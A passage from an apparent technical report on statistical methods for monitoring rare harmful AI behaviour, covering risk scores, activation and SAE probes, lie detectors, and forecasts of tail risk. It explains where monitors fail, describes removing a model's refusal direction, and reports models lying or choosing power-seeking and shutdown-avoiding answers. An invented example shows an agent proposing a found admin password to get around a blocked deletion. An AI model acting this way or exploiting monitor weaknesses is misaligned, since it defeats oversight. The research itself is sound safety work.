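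With this approach, the difficulty lies in choosing the factors. One of the four was a stay of more than five days, but an infection can itself prolong a stay. The number of steps in an agent run could mislead in the same way if agents take extra steps after they start to misbehave. Vîrtosu and colleagues did not test the score on other patients, and they present it as an illustration of a method.

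### Enriched samples

If 1 in 10,000 conversations is harmful, a random sample with 112 harmful cases contains over a million conversations. Most of the harmless ones add almost no information, so the builder can keep all the harmful cases and a small random share of the harmless ones. Epidemiologists call this a case-control sample.

Enrichment changes the apparent base rate but leaves the weights alone. Suppose the builder keeps a share r₁ of the harmful cases and a share r₀ of the harmless ones. For any combination of features, the odds of harm in the sample are r₁/r₀ times the odds in the population. In the logistic formula for a risk score, this adds the same constant to every case's log odds:

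a (sample) = a (population) + ln(r₁/r₀)

Van Smeden and colleagues relied on this property of logistic regression when they fixed the number of events in their simulated data sets. To get probabilities for the real population, the builder subtracts the constant, ln(r₁/r₀), from the fitted intercept. If half of the sample is harmful and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, r₁/r₀ is 9,999, so the intercept falls by 9.21. A case with a 99% chance of harm in the enriched sample then has only about a 1% chance in deployment.

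The weights remain valid if the logistic formula describes the population reasonably well and a case's chance of being sampled depends only on whether it is harmful, not on its features. For example, a feature that appears in half of all harmful cases and half of all harmless cases does not help predict harm. But if a keyword filter finds 80% of the harmful cases with the feature and only 20% of those without it, and the builder combines these cases with a random sample of harmless ones, the feature will appear to multiply the odds of harm by four.

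AI developers can easily break the second condition by taking harmful cases from paid testers who try to defeat the safeguards and harmless ones from ordinary users. The score could then detect testers rather than harmful behaviour. Circular analysis, in which researchers rewrite a scenario until the model misbehaves, creates a similar problem. It is much safer to oversample cases with certain features without regard to the outcome, as Järviniemi and colleagues did with goal conflict. This does not bias the weights if the formula is right.

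The correction also requires the true base rate, which an enriched sample can't provide. If the builder assumes 1 in 10,000 and the truth is 1 in 50,000, the corrected probabilities will be about five times too high. Estimating the base rate to within 20% takes about 96 harmful cases from a random sample, which at a rate of 1 in 10,000 means nearly a million accurately labelled conversations. Ranking cases therefore takes much less data than giving them accurate probabilities.

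### Probes trained on one to ten examples

Extra harmless cases still help at first. In the single-feature example, ten harmful and ten harmless cases give a squared standard error of 0.8. Increasing the harmless cases to 50 lowers it to 0.48, but adding more cannot bring it below 0.4.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested whether activation probes benefit in the same way. The two tasks were detecting spam from the activations of Gemma-2-9b and detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B. They trained 13 kinds of probe on different numbers of positive examples, focusing on one to ten, with either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). The table gives the average gain from the extra negatives for the five best probes. Sensitivity is measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

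| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |

The AUROC gains almost disappeared when there were many positives, which is consistent with the formula for the standard error. The benefit did not clearly carry over to unfamiliar data. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 with one to ten positives but lowered sensitivity by 3.1 points.

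They also asked GPT-4o-mini to write additional spam based on the real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best. It raised the AUROC by 0.026 and sensitivity by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Across all 13 probes, tripling worked best. Increasing the number ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style, and some of the synthetic emails were nearly identical. A model could easily do worse at imitating a new kind of harmful behaviour from three examples than at imitating spam.

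The word "reliable" in the title is too strong for rare harm. Spam is easy for a language model to recognise, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly. The test sets were also half positive, so the results don't show the low precision that comes with a low base rate, though this balance does not inflate AUROC or sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate.

The results also don't establish that a compact score can work with so few examples. The sparse probe was a lasso regression on 1,024 of the 16,384 SAE features in Gemma, chosen because their average activation differed most between the two classes. With one positive example, the average for that class comes from a single email, and many of the selected features may reflect its topic. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept 1,024 features because earlier work had found that probes improve with more features, with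 the gains tapering off at around 512. A score with six features would have to leave out most of the features this probe could use.

### The probability of harm for one prompt

Developers can run the same prompt many times, so they can use the probability that it produces harm as the outcome instead of a single yes or no. A prompt that produced no harm in one test still has some probability of doing so, and this probability may differ a thousandfold between two prompts that both produced no harm when tested.

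In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak to five models. They collected one response per request by always choosing the most likely next token, then 10,000 with the usual randomness. The table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful response.

| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
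|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Even rare errors by the judge can change these figures substantially. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless responses would flag at least one response to 63% of requests, even if the model always refused. This judge seems more accurate than that on Olmo's refusals, since it flagged no responses to 82% of the requests to Olmo, but it could make more mistakes on the other models' responses.

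Repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. If the true probability of a harmful response is 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 samples have a 37% chance of containing none, and reducing the standard error to a tenth of the probability takes about a million samples.

#### Sampling from an unsafe version

*Importance sampling* reduces the cost by sampling from a different model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability that the target model writes response x to the prompt, q(x) the probability that the unsafe version writes it, and h(x) equal 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if not. The quantity to estimate is the total probability of all harmful responses:

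Q = Σ p(x) × h(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) does not change the sum:

Q = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x)

This is the average of [p(x) / q(x)] × h(x) over responses from the unsafe version. The developer can therefore draw k responses from that version and calculate

estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ)

The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the target can. Suppose the target complies with a request once in 10,000 times and the unsafe version complies half the time, with the same mix of harmful responses. Each harmful response then gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the unsafe version are harmful, so the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000. The standard error is under 5% of the estimate. With 500 samples from the target itself, there is a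 95% chance of seeing no harmful responses.

Real weights vary much more than in this example. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If p is 1% higher than q at each of 300 tokens, the weight is about 20. A few responses with very large weights can make up most of the sum. The ideal unsafe version would write only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the target does. Every weight would equal Q, so a single sample would be enough to estimate it.

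Angell and colleagues approximated this ideal by weakening the target's tendency to refuse. They compared its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly removed that direction from the activations as the model wrote. To keep the unsafe version close to the target, they blended the two models' token probabilities and switched back to the target after the first few tokens, so p and q are the same from then on. They used an automatic search on 10% of the requests to choose how strongly to apply each change.

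With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for made-up facts and for sycophancy on small sets of harmless but leading questions. The reduction in samples was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

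Angell and colleagues had no reliable way to check their estimates of the smallest probabilities. They left out requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harm. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, a set of that size will usually contain no harmful samples, and even one would give an estimate of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too high. Their estimate of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4 therefore has no independent confirmation.

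The method can also miss a whole kind of harm. Suppose the target sometimes gives dangerous instructions inside a story, while the unsafe version nearly always gives them directly. Almost every run will contain no stories and produce an estimate that is too low. The estimate is still correct on average because the rare run with a story gives it a huge weight. A developer who runs the method once would probably not notice that the estimate is too low. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues have not yet tried it on multi-turn conversations or on models that reason before they answer.

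#### Using the probabilities in a score

These estimates could ease the shortage of harmful cases. With yes-or-no labels, 300 prompts might include only three harmful ones. If each prompt instead has an estimated probability, the outcome is continuous, and all 300 prompts contribute information about the weights. *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* explains that the effective sample size for a continuous outcome depends on the total number of cases. Angell and colleagues did not build such a score. Systematic errors in the estimates would also cause errors in its weights.

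A score based on the topic of a request would assign the same risk to every wording of it, but the exact wording can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to jailbreak the model. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewrite. Ordinary sampling confirmed the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 samples per wording, the original wording produced harm for 11% of requests and the worst rewrite for 61%.

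### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer also needs to know how bad the worst prompt will be among the many that users have yet to send. If F(t) is the share of prompts whose probability of harm is at most t, then the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is

1 − F(t)ⁿ

If 1 in 1,000 test prompts exceeds a threshold, a thousand new prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues applied this calculation to 30% of their rewritten prompts to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. The test was easy, though, because the random split put rewrites of the same request in both groups. The calculation also fails for thresholds that no test prompt reached, because it predicts zero risk however many new prompts there are.

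Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extend the curve beyond the worst prompt in the test. They convert each prompt's probability of harm, p, into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that the top end of many distributions has a simple shape. In that region, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line, u × ψ + v, where u is negative. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score that a share 1/n of prompts should exceed:

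ψ(n) = −(ln n + v) / u

This means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the probability of harm for the worst prompt. Suppose −ln p is 16 for the worst of 100 prompts and 8 for the worst of 1,000. The probability of harm has then risen from about 1 in 9 million to 1 in 3,000, and a test of 1,000 prompts would probably have shown no harm. If the pattern continues, the probability will be 1.8% for the worst of 10,000 prompts (−ln p = 4) and 13.5% for the worst of 100,000 (−ln p = 2).

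#### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a version of Claude without safety training wrote prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk for 10,000 to 90,000. Their method fits a line to the ten highest scores, and they compared it with a simpler one that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

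| Forecast | Tail method | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm for the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a high threshold | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response (from tests of 1,000) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

In the best-known result, 86% of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both numbers cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

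Most of these tests measured a stand-in for harm. To save compute, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would write one particular sentence about each substance, or one keyword in it, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled full responses and checked them for the keyword. Three times out of four, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%.

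The researchers also tested a setting without malicious users, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under various system prompts. Forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 using the normal distribution. Forecasts are most needed when no test prompt has made a misaligned answer more likely than not, and for those questions the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

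Ten points are few for fitting a line that must extend a hundredfold, and one unusual test prompt can change its slope. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while a popular service may receive billions of prompts a day. They also drew test and deployment prompts from the same source. If attackers discover a new technique after release, the old line no longer applies. Forecasting from a developer's own production conversations may reduce the mismatch between test and deployment prompts but does not remove it.

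#### Reaching rare behaviour in steps

Later work has removed some of these restrictions. Importance sampling, which Jones and colleagues had suggested for reducing the cost, lets a developer estimate the probability of any harmful response instead of one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues have not yet used their estimates to extend the fitted line. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, take a different approach that requires only the model's responses. Their method, RareTrap, is a form of *sequential Monte Carlo*, which replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones:

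1. Draw a set of random prompts and measure how severe each response is.
2. Keep the most severe share, for example the top 10%, and use the least severe of these as a threshold.
3. Make small random changes to the prompts that remain, and accept a change only if the response stays above the threshold.
4. Repeat with the new set until some responses reach the target severity.

Each round multiplies the probability by the share kept. If three rounds keep 10% each and 20 of the last 100 prompts reach the target, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Eshra and colleagues reported estimates from as few as 200 responses and applied the method to ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

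So far, compact risk scores have measured only excessively long and repetitive responses, which waste computing power. Length suits the method because the search can move from slightly overlong responses to worse ones. A judge that returns only "harmful" or "harmless" provides no intermediate steps, so the builder would need a graded measure of harm. Even then, the search could miss a dangerous prompt that has no moderately dangerous neighbours.

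The probabilities also refer to an artificial population of prompts. RareTrap uses a second language model to convert random numbers into the tokens of each prompt, and the estimates change with the choice of that model. Eshra and colleagues therefore advise using the probabilities to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

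## Selecting a few predictors and turning them into points

Once a builder has labelled cases and a list of candidate predictors, they must decide which predictors to keep and how many points to give each. Many builders select the predictors first and then round their weights. Some newer methods make both decisions together.

### The problem in symbols

Let yᵢ be +1 if case i was harmful and −1 if it was not, and let xᵢ₁, xᵢ₂ and so on be the values of its features. A score multiplies each feature by a weight w and adds a constant w₀. The usual measure of how badly it fits the data is the *logistic loss*:

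loss = Σ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ × (w₀ + w₁xᵢ₁ + w₂xᵢ₂ + …)))

Each term is minus the logarithm of the probability that the score gave to what actually happened. If a case was harmful, a score that gave it a 90% chance of harm adds 0.11 to the loss, and a score that gave it 10% adds 2.30. As Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) put it in *FasterRisk*, the task is to minimise this loss under three restrictions:

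- at most k of the weights differ from zero
- every weight is a whole number
- every weight lies between −5 and 5, or within other limits that the builder sets

These restrictions make the problem very hard to solve exactly. The earlier reward-hacking example had 96,000 candidate features. There are about 10²⁷ ways to pick six of them, and each set of six allows a million combinations of points.

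Minimising the number of wrong yes-or-no decisions works poorly when harm is rare. If 1 case in 10,000 is harmful, a rule that labels every case "harmless" is right 99.99% of the time. Ustun and Rudin add that a score built to make the fewest errors may work well at its one cut-off without giving usable probabilities. They also warn against judging a score by its calibration alone. When an outcome is rare, a score that gives every case the same low probability can look well calibrated, although it does not separate harmful cases from harmless ones.

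### Shortcuts: stepwise selection and penalties

*Stepwise selection* adds or removes one feature at a time. The forward version starts with no features and at each step adds the one that most lowers the loss when combined with those already chosen. It stops when it has k features or no remaining candidate is statistically significant. The backward version starts with all the candidates and repeatedly drops the weakest, so it needs more cases than candidates.

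Forward selection can go wrong because it never removes a predictor once it has added it. Suppose agents are more likely to do harm when they have broad permissions and when their instructions conflict, and both situations also lead to long runs. Run length could then be the best single predictor, even though permissions and conflict make the best pair. Forward selection would start with run length and keep it. Significance tests do little to screen out useless predictors when there are many candidates. If all 96,000 candidates were useless, about 4,800 would still pass a test at the 5% level.

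The lasso, one of the penalised regressions described earlier, considers all the candidates at once by minimising

loss + λ × Σ|wⱼ|

A λ large enough to reduce thousands of candidates to six also pulls the remaining weights strongly towards zero. When two features are nearly identical, the lasso tends to keep one of them more or less arbitrarily. The *elastic net* combines the lasso and ridge penalties:

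loss + λ × [α × Σ|wⱼ| + (1 − α) × Σwⱼ²]

Setting α to 1 gives the lasso, and setting it to 0 gives ridge regression, which keeps every feature. Values in between tend to keep similar features together, which makes the selection less arbitrary but the list longer.

Neither penalty limits the number of features directly, so the builder has to try many settings and may still not get a model of the desired size. Liu and colleagues fitted 1,100 elastic-net models per dataset, using 11 values of α and 100 of λ. With two of their rounding methods, none of the 1,100 models for a mammography dataset had exactly ten features.

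Rounding causes more damage. In an example from the same paper, the lasso produces weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15. Rounding them to the nearest whole number gives 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes half of the features and makes the strongest count no more than the third. Multiplying the weights by 3.45 before rounding gives 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, which preserves the proportions quite well. Multiplying by 3 gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 0, which drops a feature and gives different points to two features with almost equal weights. The crudest rule, called the Burgess method after the author of the 1928 parole model, gives every selected feature one point, as SAFE does.

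A builder can undo the lasso's shrinkage by refitting the selected features without a penalty, but this will not bring back a feature the lasso wrongly dropped. Liu and colleagues treat the shrinkage as a defect, and they are probably right for large datasets. But some shrinkage helps when there are only a few dozen harmful cases, as the earlier calculation of the shrinkage factor shows.

### RiskSLIM: a search with a proof

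Direct search includes the limit on features and the whole-number rule in the problem itself. Ustun and Rudin call their method RiskSLIM, for Risk-calibrated Supersparse Linear Integer Model. It considers only small whole-number weights and minimises

loss + C × (number of non-zero weights)

The penalty C is the same for a feature with one point as for a feature with five, so it does not shrink the weights of the features that remain.

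Calculating the loss requires a pass through all the data, which is too slow to repeat for every combination of weights. RiskSLIM therefore replaces the loss with a cheaper approximation and improves it as the search goes on:

1. Calculate the loss and its slope at one set of weights. Together they define a flat surface that touches the true loss at that point. The loss is bowl-shaped, so the surface never lies above it.
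2. Find the best whole-number weights according to the surfaces collected so far. The result is a lower limit, because no permitted score can do better than this.
3. Calculate the true loss at those weights and add a new surface there.
4. Stop when the lower limit meets the result of the best score found so far. That score is then provably the best one possible.

Older algorithms of this kind stall on whole-number problems because step 2 takes exponentially longer as surfaces accumulate. Ustun and Rudin avoid this by adding the surfaces during a single search that divides the possible weights into regions and discards any region whose lower limit is worse than the best score found.

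The proof helps a builder find out why a score performs badly. If RiskSLIM proves that no six-feature score fits better and the fit is still poor, searching longer won't help, and the builder needs more features or better ones. The builder can also add rules, for example that a warning sign must never lower the risk, and see how much each rule worsens the fit. But the proof covers only the derivation set, so a score that fits a dozen harmful cases as well as possible can still fail on new ones.

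RiskSLIM also fixes the value of a point. Its weights are log odds, so each point multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7. A feature that multiplies the odds by 1.5, as goal conflict did in the UK AISI study, has a weight of 0.41. Because points are whole numbers, RiskSLIM can only give the feature 0 points, which leaves it out, or at least 1 point, which greatly exaggerates its effect.

### FasterRisk: a pool of scores in minutes

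Liu and colleagues, who include Rudin, removed this restriction in their own method, FasterRisk, by dividing the total by a multiplier m:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + points) / m))

When m is 2.5, each point multiplies the odds by about 1.5. In the earlier risk-score notation, c is 1/m and a is w₀/m. The user still sees only small whole numbers, and the multiplier affects only the table that converts totals into probabilities.

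FasterRisk first looks for a good solution with at most k features, without requiring whole-number coefficients. It calculates how much each feature would lower the loss by itself and keeps the ten best. It then tries adding every other feature to each of these, refits the most promising combinations, and keeps the ten best pairs. It continues until it reaches k features. This *beam search* is forward selection that keeps ten sets at each step instead of one. In the example with long runs, permissions would probably be among the ten best single features, so the search could still find the pair of permissions and conflict. It can fail when the best set of k features does not contain any of the smaller sets it kept.

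FasterRisk next builds a pool of alternatives by taking one feature out of the best solution, trying others in its place, and keeping a replacement if the loss is at most 30% higher. In one run on the mammography data, it produced two five-item scores for the risk that a breast lesion is malignant. Both included an irregular shape (4 points), a circumscribed margin (−5), a spiculated margin (2) and an age of 60 or more (3). The fifth item was an oval shape (−2) in one score and an age of 45 or more (1) in the other. Their AUROCs on test data were 0.853 and 0.859, so a doctor could reasonably choose whichever made more medical sense.

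The 30% tolerance is too loose for rare harm. Suppose 1% of cases are harmful and the predictors are as good as the earlier sample-size calculation assumed, with an R² at 15% of its maximum. The best score then has a loss only about 14% lower than predicting the same risk for every case. A score with a loss 30% higher than the best would be worse than that constant prediction, so the tolerance would exclude almost nothing. A builder would need a much stricter limit.

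Finally, FasterRisk turns every solution in the pool into points. It tries 20 multipliers, from 1 up to the value at which the largest weight becomes 5. For each multiplier, it rounds the multiplied weights one at a time, choosing which weight to round next and in which direction based on the rounding errors so far. Suppose two features always occur together and each has a weight of 2.5. Rounding both up would give cases with these features 6 points instead of 5, so FasterRisk would round one up and the other down. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much this rounding can increase the loss. The limit is zero when the weights are already whole numbers and largest when they lie halfway between two.

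#### How the two methods compare

Liu and colleagues gave RiskSLIM 15 minutes for each score. The table shows the largest score it finished within that time.

| What the score predicts | Cases | Features | Largest score finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, from a biopsy | 683 | 9 | All sizes tested |
| Breast cancer, from a mammogram | 961 | 14 | All sizes tested |
| Poisonous mushrooms | 8,124 | 113 | 7 features |
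| High income | 32,561 | 36 | 4 features |
| Response to a bank's marketing call | 41,188 | 55 | 3 features |
| Re-arrest within two years | 6,907 | 134 | 2 features |
| Default on a loan | 10,459 | 1,917 | 1 feature |

RiskSLIM also ran out of time on a dataset of spam emails and on a Dutch reoffending dataset with 2,024 features. FasterRisk took less than 100 seconds on both. RiskSLIM got further on a mushroom dataset with 113 features than on a bank customer dataset with 55, so the number of features does not fully explain the delays. Liu and colleagues suggest that RiskSLIM also struggles when features are highly correlated, as SAE features can be.

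FasterRisk was also more accurate. Liu and colleagues report higher AUROCs for it than for RiskSLIM and the rounded elastic-net models in five-fold cross-validation, which tests a score on each fifth of the data after building it on the rest. The advantage was largest on the re-arrest and loan data, and running RiskSLIM for an hour did not close the gap. Liu and colleagues attribute the advantage over RiskSLIM mainly to the multiplier, so some of it comes from allowing more flexible scores rather than from a better search. Even a score proven to be the best possible without a multiplier can be less accurate than a good score with one.

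None of these datasets resembles the problem of rare harm in AI models. Their outcomes are far more common, and 2,024 features is about a fiftieth of the 96,000 that a set of SAEs can supply. SAE features also vary continuously, while a points table works best with yes-or-no items. FasterRisk creates a separate yes-or-no item for each possible cut-off, which expanded a small loan dataset to 1,917 features. With just ten cut-offs per SAE feature, 96,000 candidates would become 960,000. A developer would have to screen the features before running either method, and the screening would use up some of the information in the few harmful cases.

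### An invented score for an agent

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the probability that an agent's next action will be unauthorised. A search has selected five yes-or-no items and a multiplier of 1.44, which makes each point double the odds.

| Item | Fitted weight | Weight × 1.44 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's goal conflicts with the user's request | 1.32 | 1.90 | 2 |
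| The agent can change files or accounts that its task does not involve | 2.15 | 3.10 | 3 |
| The system has refused one of the agent's earlier actions | 1.45 | 2.09 | 2 |
| A person must approve any irreversible action | −1.30 | −1.87 | −2 |
| The agent's written reasoning proposes a way around a restriction | 2.71 | 3.90 | 4 |

With no points, the odds of an unauthorised action are 1 to 10,000, so a is −9.21. The value of c is 1/1.44, or 0.693. The formula is then

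p = 1 / (1 + exp(9.21 − 0.693 × total))

Now suppose an agent is clearing old files from a company's shared storage. Its operator and user want the same thing (0 points). It can delete other teams' files (3), and the system has already refused one deletion (2). A person must approve permanent deletions (−2). In its reasoning, the agent proposes to log in with an administrator's password it found in a configuration file (4). The total is 7. Seven doublings multiply the odds by 128, giving odds of 128 to 10,000, or a probability of 1.3%. The fitted weights would have given 1.5%, so rounding made little difference here.

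| Total | −2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0025% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.32% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 17% |

With a break-even probability of 1%, the developer should block the action at 7 points but not at 6, where the probability of harm is 0.64%. Even at the highest possible total, 11, the action has an 83% chance of being harmless.

### What a small number of features costs

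Four of the five invented items describe the agent's situation. A developer who wants to use activations instead has to reduce a dictionary of SAE features to a handful. *Top-k selection* is a common way to do this. For each feature, the developer calculates

difference = |average activation in positive cases − average activation in negative cases|

and keeps the k features with the largest differences. This takes very little time even for a million features, but it has two weaknesses. It judges each feature separately, so it can fill the list with near-duplicates. It also ignores how much a feature varies within each group. A feature that averages 10 in harmful cases and 8 in harmless ones ranks above a feature that averages 0.5 and 0, even if the first varies so widely that the groups overlap and the second separates them perfectly.

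In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used top-k selection to test SAE features on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as spotting spam or identifying front-page headlines. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text, recorded its activations at the last token, and trained classifiers on up to 1,024 examples. Their SAE classifiers were lasso regressions on the selected features, usually 16 for readability or 128 for accuracy. They compared these with logistic regression and four other methods trained on the ordinary activations.

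To judge whether SAE features helped, the team imagined a practitioner who tries several methods and uses the one that does best on validation data. Given SAE classifiers as an option, the practitioner would choose one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUROC on test data would be slightly lower than without them. The team also found no average benefit when examples were scarce, when one class was much smaller than the other, or when some labels were wrong. The smaller class always made up at least 5% of the examples, which is 500 times the rate of an outcome that occurs in 1 in 10,000 cases.

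In nearly all tasks, the AUROC rose, usually gradually, as Kantamneni and colleagues increased the number of features from 1 to 512. This suggests that cutting a monitor to six features would often reduce its accuracy and that there is no natural point at which to stop adding features. Even 16 features are more than twice as many as the kidney specialists wanted in their scores. A better search may reduce the loss, since the team used top-k selection, whereas FasterRisk would look for the best combination of 16.

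#### One feature that looked perfect

For some tasks, a single feature was almost enough. The best feature for detecting the phrase "living room" in English texts had an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase. Tests in English would not have revealed this weakness in a score built on the feature.

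Using more features did not always help. SAE classifiers often performed worse on changed data than ordinary logistic regression did. For three of the tasks where the SAE classifiers did badly, Kantamneni and colleagues asked a language model to rank eight selected features by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on the changed data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another. In the third task, the classifier needed all eight. The gains were small compared with how much the classifiers' performance had fallen when the data changed.

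The descriptions can also be wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In a points table, this label would mislead everyone who used the score. Reading the features was still useful for distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's. A feature with an AUROC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation, which led the team to discover that the machine-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The team made the same discovery with an ordinary regression by looking at which words produced its highest scores.

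The best argument for using few features came from a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those disputed sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the language models most often, followed by a classifier with 128 features and then ordinary regression. Having fewer weights may have made it harder to learn the mistakes in the labels. This could help with rare harm, where most positive labels from an automated judge may be false. However, this is only one dataset, and all the classifiers were about equally accurate across all the corrected labels.

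#### Sparse features for detecting lies

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made a similar comparison for an outcome closer to harm. They trained detectors on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. One set used the ordinary ("dense") activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Gemma-2-27B, and the other used SAE features from the same layer. The table gives the AUROC of the logistic regressions. For the last two columns, which show what was possible with better training data, the team asked the model whether its last response had been deceptive, read the activations at that point, and trained on half of each test set.

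| What the model lies about | Dense | SAE | Dense, trained on the same lies | SAE, trained on the same lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example by claiming to be human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| The answer to a question about biological or cyber risks | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

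SAE features were about as good as dense activations, and the team did not test whether the small differences were due to chance. The choice of training examples mattered far more than the choice between SAE features and dense activations. Neither version would make a usable monitor. For lies about hazardous knowledge, both scored honest answers higher than lies most of the time.

In this experiment, "sparse" meant that few SAE features were active at any one token, not that the detector used few features. The regression could give a weight to each of the SAE's 131,072 features, so the detector had many more weights than the dense version. The results of Moustafa and colleagues therefore show that converting activations into SAE features loses little information about lies, but they do not show how well a detector would work with only six features.

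### Should the features be causes?

Top-k selection does not distinguish a feature that produces harmful behaviour from one that merely accompanies it, such as the full stop at the end of ChatGPT's texts. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, selected features by testing their effects. They studied *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehaviour after narrowly flawed training that Chen and colleagues tried to forecast. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a copy that they had trained to give bad financial advice, and reduced about 131,000 SAE features to 20 in three stages:

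1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to provoke misbehaviour and measured how much each feature's average activation differed between them. They kept the 250 features that had increased most and the 250 that had decreased most.
2. They tested each of the 500 by *steering*, which means adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. A good candidate made the original model misbehave when they pushed it one way and made the misaligned model behave better when they pushed it the other way. About 80 features remained.
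3. They steered with each of these at different strengths, found the strongest setting at which no more than 10% of the responses were incoherent, and kept the 20 features with the largest effects.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu then repeated the training on bad financial advice with a penalty for moving these 20 features in the harmful direction. Without the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to 40% of a separate set of prompts. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but also made 12% of the responses incoherent. Penalising the 20 features with the largest differences from stage 1 worked only partly, and penalising 20 random features did not work. Many features had evidently changed along with the behaviour without contributing to it.

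Causes of the outcome are preferable as predictors because their relation to it is more likely to hold in a new setting. The 20 features came from a model trained on financial advice, but penalising them also reduced misalignment by 93% on average across six domains, including legal advice and insecure code. Causes are also harder to game. An attacker can remove a full stop without making a response less harmful, whereas suppressing a cause should make the harm less likely.

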